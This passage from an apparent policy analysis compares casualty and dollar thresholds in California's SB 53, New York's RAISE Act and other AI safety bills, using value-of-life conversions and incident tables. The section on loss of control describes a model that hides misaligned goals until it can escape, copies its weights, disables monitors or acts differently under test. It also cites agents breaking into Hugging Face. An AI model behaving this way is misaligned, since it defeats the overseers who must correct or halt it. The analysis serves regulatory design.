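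SB 53's listed pathways already select roughly that subset of incidents. They cover a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, but not a chatbot that gives bad advice about a sprained ankle. The severity threshold then excludes the smaller events within those pathways, which are the ones most worth studying. This favours a very low threshold for reporting, or none, as long as the pathways stay narrow.

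Marriott's complaint about attention has some merit for planning. If qualifying events followed the curve for terrorist attacks, 62% of them would have 100 casualties or fewer, and a safety team that divided its time in proportion to frequency would spend most of it on those events. California allows developers to set separate tiers for larger disasters but doesn't require them to.

A low figure may not guard against larger disasters even when the smaller and larger harms share a cause. In comments on his proposal, Weil wrote that punitive damages should depend on how far the cheapest precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. Otherwise, he conceded, developers might prevent the smaller harms that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophe. For instance, a company could train its model to refuse questions about the one toxin that had appeared in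 the news, which would prevent a repeat of that incident but do almost nothing to prevent a pandemic.

### Loss of control may not injure anyone first

The precursor argument is weakest for a model that escapes human control. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes a system that reveals its misaligned goals in a minor incident, which lets its developer reprogram it or shut it down. A system that better understood its situation might instead behave well until it could break free, in which case the first casualties could come in the disaster itself.

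If that happened, casualties would not follow a power law. There might be hundreds of incidents that hurt nobody, then one with an enormous toll, and nothing in between. No casualty threshold, whether 50 or five, would give a warning. Weil accepts this limit in his own proposal, which can deter large incidents only when they are associated with smaller, more likely ones.

There could still be precursors, but they would be actions by a model, such as copying its own weights, disabling a monitor or behaving differently when it detects a test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gave a warning of this kind, so the injury requirement in the reporting rules matters more here than the threshold does.

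A planning duty is less affected, because it requires a developer to consider what an escape could lead to. But a model that could cause a disaster after escaping could probably cause a very large one, so a threshold of 5,000 deaths would make developers plan for much the same scenarios as a threshold of fifty.

### Is a low figure a disguise?

A sceptic could object that people who fear human extinction chose a modest number to win a law that their real concern couldn't justify. There is some historical support for this. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", and its Action Fund then co-sponsored a bill with a threshold of $500 million.

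But the supporters did little to hide their motive, and legislators knew what the sponsors were worried about. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the statement in its analysis of SB 1047 and noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

A better version of the objection is that a low figure lets supporters avoid defending any estimate of how likely extinction is. Supporters of a planning duty don't need such an estimate, because a plan costs little enough to be worth making for much smaller disasters. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity could therefore still support the duty.

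The objection is much stronger for a power to halt models. In the earlier example, a halt without strong evidence of danger was worth its cost only against losses above about $111 billion. Preventing a disaster with 60 casualties would not justify that cost, so an official who ordered a halt for that reason should have to name a far larger danger and give evidence for it.

Raising the threshold would not make the law less speculative. Officials can compare a forecast of 60 casualties or a billion dollars in damage with real poisonings, cyberattacks and software failures. If the law covered only disasters with more than 10 million deaths, developers would have to plan solely for events that no AI system has come close to causing, and officials would have almost nothing to check the plans against.

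## Choosing a figure, with worked numbers

A drafter who uses a severity threshold still has to choose the numbers, and neither California nor New York provided a calculation to copy. One useful check is whether the threshold's casualty and dollar figures describe harms of about the same size.

### Do the two halves agree?

The value of a statistical life, the dollar value a government assigns to preventing one expected death in cost-benefit analysis, puts deaths and dollars on one scale. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024.

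| Threshold | Casualty figure in dollars, if every casualty dies | Dollar figure in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: "mass casualties" or $500 million | No number to convert | About 35 |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act: 50 or $1 billion | $710 million | About 70 |
| RAISE Act as first passed: 100 or $1 billion | $1.42 billion | About 70 |

Fifty deaths and a billion dollars are surprisingly close in value for numbers that probably came from bargaining. At $14 million per death, fifty deaths come to $700 million. New York's original pair was about as close, but its casualty figure was the harder one to reach. The figures in the developers' voluntary policies are much further apart. Two thousand deaths come to $28 billion, a seventh of the $200 billion that those policies roughly treat as equivalent.

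The department's value reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks, not the worth of any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

Both state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, but the US Department of Transportation doesn't. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) values a serious injury at 10.5% of a death, a severe one at 26.6% and a critical one at 59.3%. On that scale, 51 deaths come to $724 million, 51 critical injuries to about $430 million and 51 serious injuries to $76 million. The casualty figure can therefore be worth anything from nearly three-quarters of the dollar figure down to a thirteenth of it. By one count, the Tokyo attack killed 12 people and severely injured 54, which comes to about $370 million.

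Many people object to pricing lives at all. The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued in 2004 that studies of risky jobs, a main source for these values, wrongly assume that workers know the dangers and are free to refuse them. The values also depend on debatable choices about whose lives to price. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a policy in 2024 of valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, up to about $26 million, and withdrew it in February 2026. At $26 million each, the deaths of 50 children come to $1.3 billion, so the casualty figure would then exceed the billion-dollar one.

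These are good reasons for caution when a government decides whose safety to pay for, but they are weaker objections to a consistency check, because any law with both a casualty figure and a dollar figure already implies an exchange rate between them. In SB 53, that rate is about $20 million per casualty.

To make the halves match for deaths, a legislature could cut the dollar figure to about $700 million or raise the casualty figure to 70. Neither change seems urgent, because most of the disasters examined earlier were far from both figures. Even if neither figure changes, the match will shift as the department's value rises. In 2012 the value was $9.1 million, so a billion dollars equalled about 110 deaths. If it keeps growing at about 3.5% a year, a billion dollars will equal 50 deaths in about 2035 and fewer after that.

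LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warns that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, and gives training compute as its example. The dollar figure is more vulnerable to this than the casualty figure because inflation erodes it. SB 1047 included a yearly inflation adjustment, which a new law could copy in a sentence. A drafter could also define the dollar figure as 50 times the department's value. That would keep the two figures equivalent, but it would write a price for life into the statute and let a federal department change a state's threshold by revising its method.

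### Four candidate thresholds

The next table applies four possible thresholds to five events from earlier sections. As before, it does not account for the listed pathways or the fact that none of these events involved a frontier model. "Over" means the event exceeds at least one of the two figures.

| Event | 10 casualties or $100 million | 50 or $1 billion | 100 or $1 billion | 1,000 or $100 billion |
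|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Over | Over | Over | Under |
| One 737 MAX crash | Over | Over | Over | Under |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Over | Depends on reading, probably over | Depends on reading, probably under | Under |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Over | Depends on reading, probably under | Depends on reading, probably under | Under |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Depends on reading, probably over | Depends on reading | Depends on reading | Under |

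Raising the threshold from 50 to 100 casualties doesn't change any of the clear results. It only makes the Tokyo attack harder to include. Under the aviation definition of a serious injury, about one in eight of the people still in hospital the next day would need to have stayed more than 48 hours for the attack to count, instead of one in 19.

Better definitions would settle more than a different number, because whether the anthrax letters and the CrowdStrike outage meet the threshold depends on which losses count. A drafter with limited time should define "serious injury" and "loss of property" before arguing about whether the figure should be 50 or 100.

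The lowest threshold removes most of the doubt about which events qualify. The Tokyo attack exceeds it on deaths alone, the anthrax letters exceed it on the smallest cleanup estimate, and the CrowdStrike outage would exceed it if each repair cost $12. Its death and dollar figures are also fairly close, since 10 deaths are valued at $142 million. The drawback is that it covers many more events, about 9.5 times as many as a threshold of 50 deaths if AI incidents followed the curve for terrorist attacks.

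The highest threshold excludes all five events, and its death and dollar figures are far from equivalent, since 1,000 deaths are valued at only $14.2 billion. Some disasters, including Bhopal and Fukushima, would still exceed it. But the deadliest known chemical incident in the terrorism database killed 200 people, so a developer planning for misuse by terrorist groups would have no past chemical attack of that size to work from.

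### Signs of a badly set figure

A figure is too high if no plausible event of a listed kind would exceed it. A drafter can test this by asking for three concrete scenarios, each with a casualty estimate and the basis for it. If the only scenarios anyone can offer involve the end of civilisation, the law will produce plans that nobody can check.

A figure is too low to trigger an expensive duty if routine events exceed it. The count should include only events that occur through the specified pathways, or it will be misleading. Road crashes that kill or seriously injure more than 10 people are fairly common worldwide, but almost none would involve a model committing murder or evading control. The choice of figure should depend on how many qualifying events officials should expect in a year and whether they have the staff to handle them.

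Having separate casualty and dollar figures also creates a problem when an attack causes both deaths and damage. The attack in the first section's example, with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage, does about $1.47 billion of harm at the department's value, yet SB 53 excludes it because it reaches neither figure. An attack that seriously injures 51 people and causes no damage counts, though it does only about $76 million of harm. The problem doesn't arise for a 737 MAX crash, which falls far below the dollar figure but exceeds the casualty figure, because the harm is mainly loss of life and either figure is enough.

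A law could instead give casualties a dollar value, add property damage, and set a single threshold for the total. A threshold of $1 billion would cover the mixed attack but no longer cover the Tokyo attack, so it would have to be lower, perhaps $300 million. Legislators would also have to vote openly on a dollar value for each death. It would be easier to keep the two figures and add a combined test, such as 25 casualties together with $500 million of damage.

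### One figure for every duty

The simplest design uses one threshold throughout the law. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* summarises the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which came close to this design by combining safety documents and incident reports with a release ban. The FRONTIER Act as introduced uses one definition for plans, audits and emergency orders.

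A law that uses one definition for every duty is easy to draft and to learn. Engineers, auditors and judges all work with the same definition, and a ruling on what counts as a serious injury under one duty applies to all of them. A single definition also makes it easier for states to align their laws.

The disadvantage is that bargaining over the figure tends to center on the duty that burdens developers most. If 50 casualties can lead to a halt, developers have good reason to push for 500, and the planning duty then no longer covers events with 51 to 500 casualties. The same problem arises in reverse when a legislature later adds a blocking power to a disclosure law. Anthropic's October draft created it by using California's planning figures in court proceedings.

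### A separate figure for each duty

The alternative is to set each figure according to what the duty costs. The table converts the break-even losses from the earlier invented examples into deaths.

| Duty | Break-even loss | Equivalent in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Extending an existing plan | $50 million | About 4 |
| Writing a plan | $500 million | About 35 |
| Halting a model, with strong evidence of danger | $6.2 billion | About 435 |
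| Halting a model, without it | $111 billion | About 7,800 |

On these numbers, California's threshold of 50 casualties is slightly too high for a new plan, far too high for extending an existing one, and far too low for a halt that costs $5 billion. The inputs are made up, so nobody should copy the amounts into a bill. The large gap between the thresholds for planning and halting is more reliable, because under almost any assumptions, stopping a widely used model will cost far more than writing a plan for it.

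For halts, a drafter could replace the two figures with one for expected loss, the probability of the disaster multiplied by its size. If a halt costs $5 billion and removes 90% of the risk, it is worth its cost when the expected loss exceeds about $5.6 billion, or about 390 deaths. A 10% chance of 4,000 deaths or a 50% chance of 800 would qualify. Officials would have to state a probability, which they could easily get wrong, but a court could at least see what they had assumed.

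Using a different figure for each duty gives both sides more to fight over, and people will confuse the figures. A drafter can limit the confusion by defining the harm once, with one set of pathways and counting rules, and changing only the number from duty to duty.

None of the laws and bills compared so far sets one figure for a plan and a higher one for a halt. SB 53 is the closest existing law. It uses 50 casualties or a billion dollars for plans but a single injury for two of its reporting triggers.

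### Reporting with no casualty figure

A legislature could drop the severity threshold for reporting and instead list events that must be reported, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or reaching a set level on a test of weapons knowledge. American aviation rules already work partly this way. An airline must notify federal investigators immediately if an aircraft's flight controls fail, even if the plane lands safely and nobody is hurt.

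The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules come closest among current bills, since most of their triggers don't require harm. New York's first version and SB 1047 had similar provisions. SB 53 moved away from this design in the summer of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists, among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm". The gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed was therefore probably a concession rather than a drafting mistake.

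This design gives officials an early warning and spares a developer from having to estimate, within hours of a break-in, how many people it might have killed.

One objection is that officials could receive too many reports to read. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Dozens of reports a year would be manageable, but thousands might not be, and escapes could become much more common as companies run more agents. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The state could require a report of every escape and use a severity figure of 50 potential casualties to decide which ones staff investigate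 first.

A more serious objection is that developers might look less hard for problems they would have to report. Confidentiality helps, and so does a rule that a prompt report can't by itself lead to a penalty. Capability triggers can also become outdated, since a test that is hard this year may be trivial for every new model next year. Someone would have to keep revising the list, whereas a trigger such as "the model broke into another company's computers" is unlikely to go out of date.

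California may return to this design. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency that include wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. A bill granting the shutdown power would have to define an emergency, and the easy choice would be to borrow SB 53's figures. CalMatters says the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That is a better starting point because it depends on whether anyone else will act in time.

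### Who can change the figures

California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of models and developers each year, but not the severity threshold. The public could comment on those definitions until June 1, 2026, according to the department's page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no end date for the review.

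The department can only make recommendations on the definitions it reviews, and it must align those recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the act's purposes. Earlier proposals would have delegated more. SB 1047 would have required yearly regulations updating the definition of a covered model, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. None of these powers extended to the harm figures.

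Changing California's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars therefore requires an ordinary bill. Legislators can introduce one from December 7, 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign any that pass after he takes office. The simplest way to avoid relying on a new bill each time would be to add "catastrophic risk" to the department's list. That would take one line, although the department would need advice from disaster researchers as well as computer scientists.

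New York's procedure is more flexible because its yearly report can recommend new figures. The New York State Senate's text also lets the office that administers the act adopt rules to implement it and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could not change "more than fifty people" by rule, because that figure is in the statute. But it could probably define a serious injury, and arguably require reports of near misses, without waiting for the legislature. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power, and expressly lets it write regulations only to accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's own.
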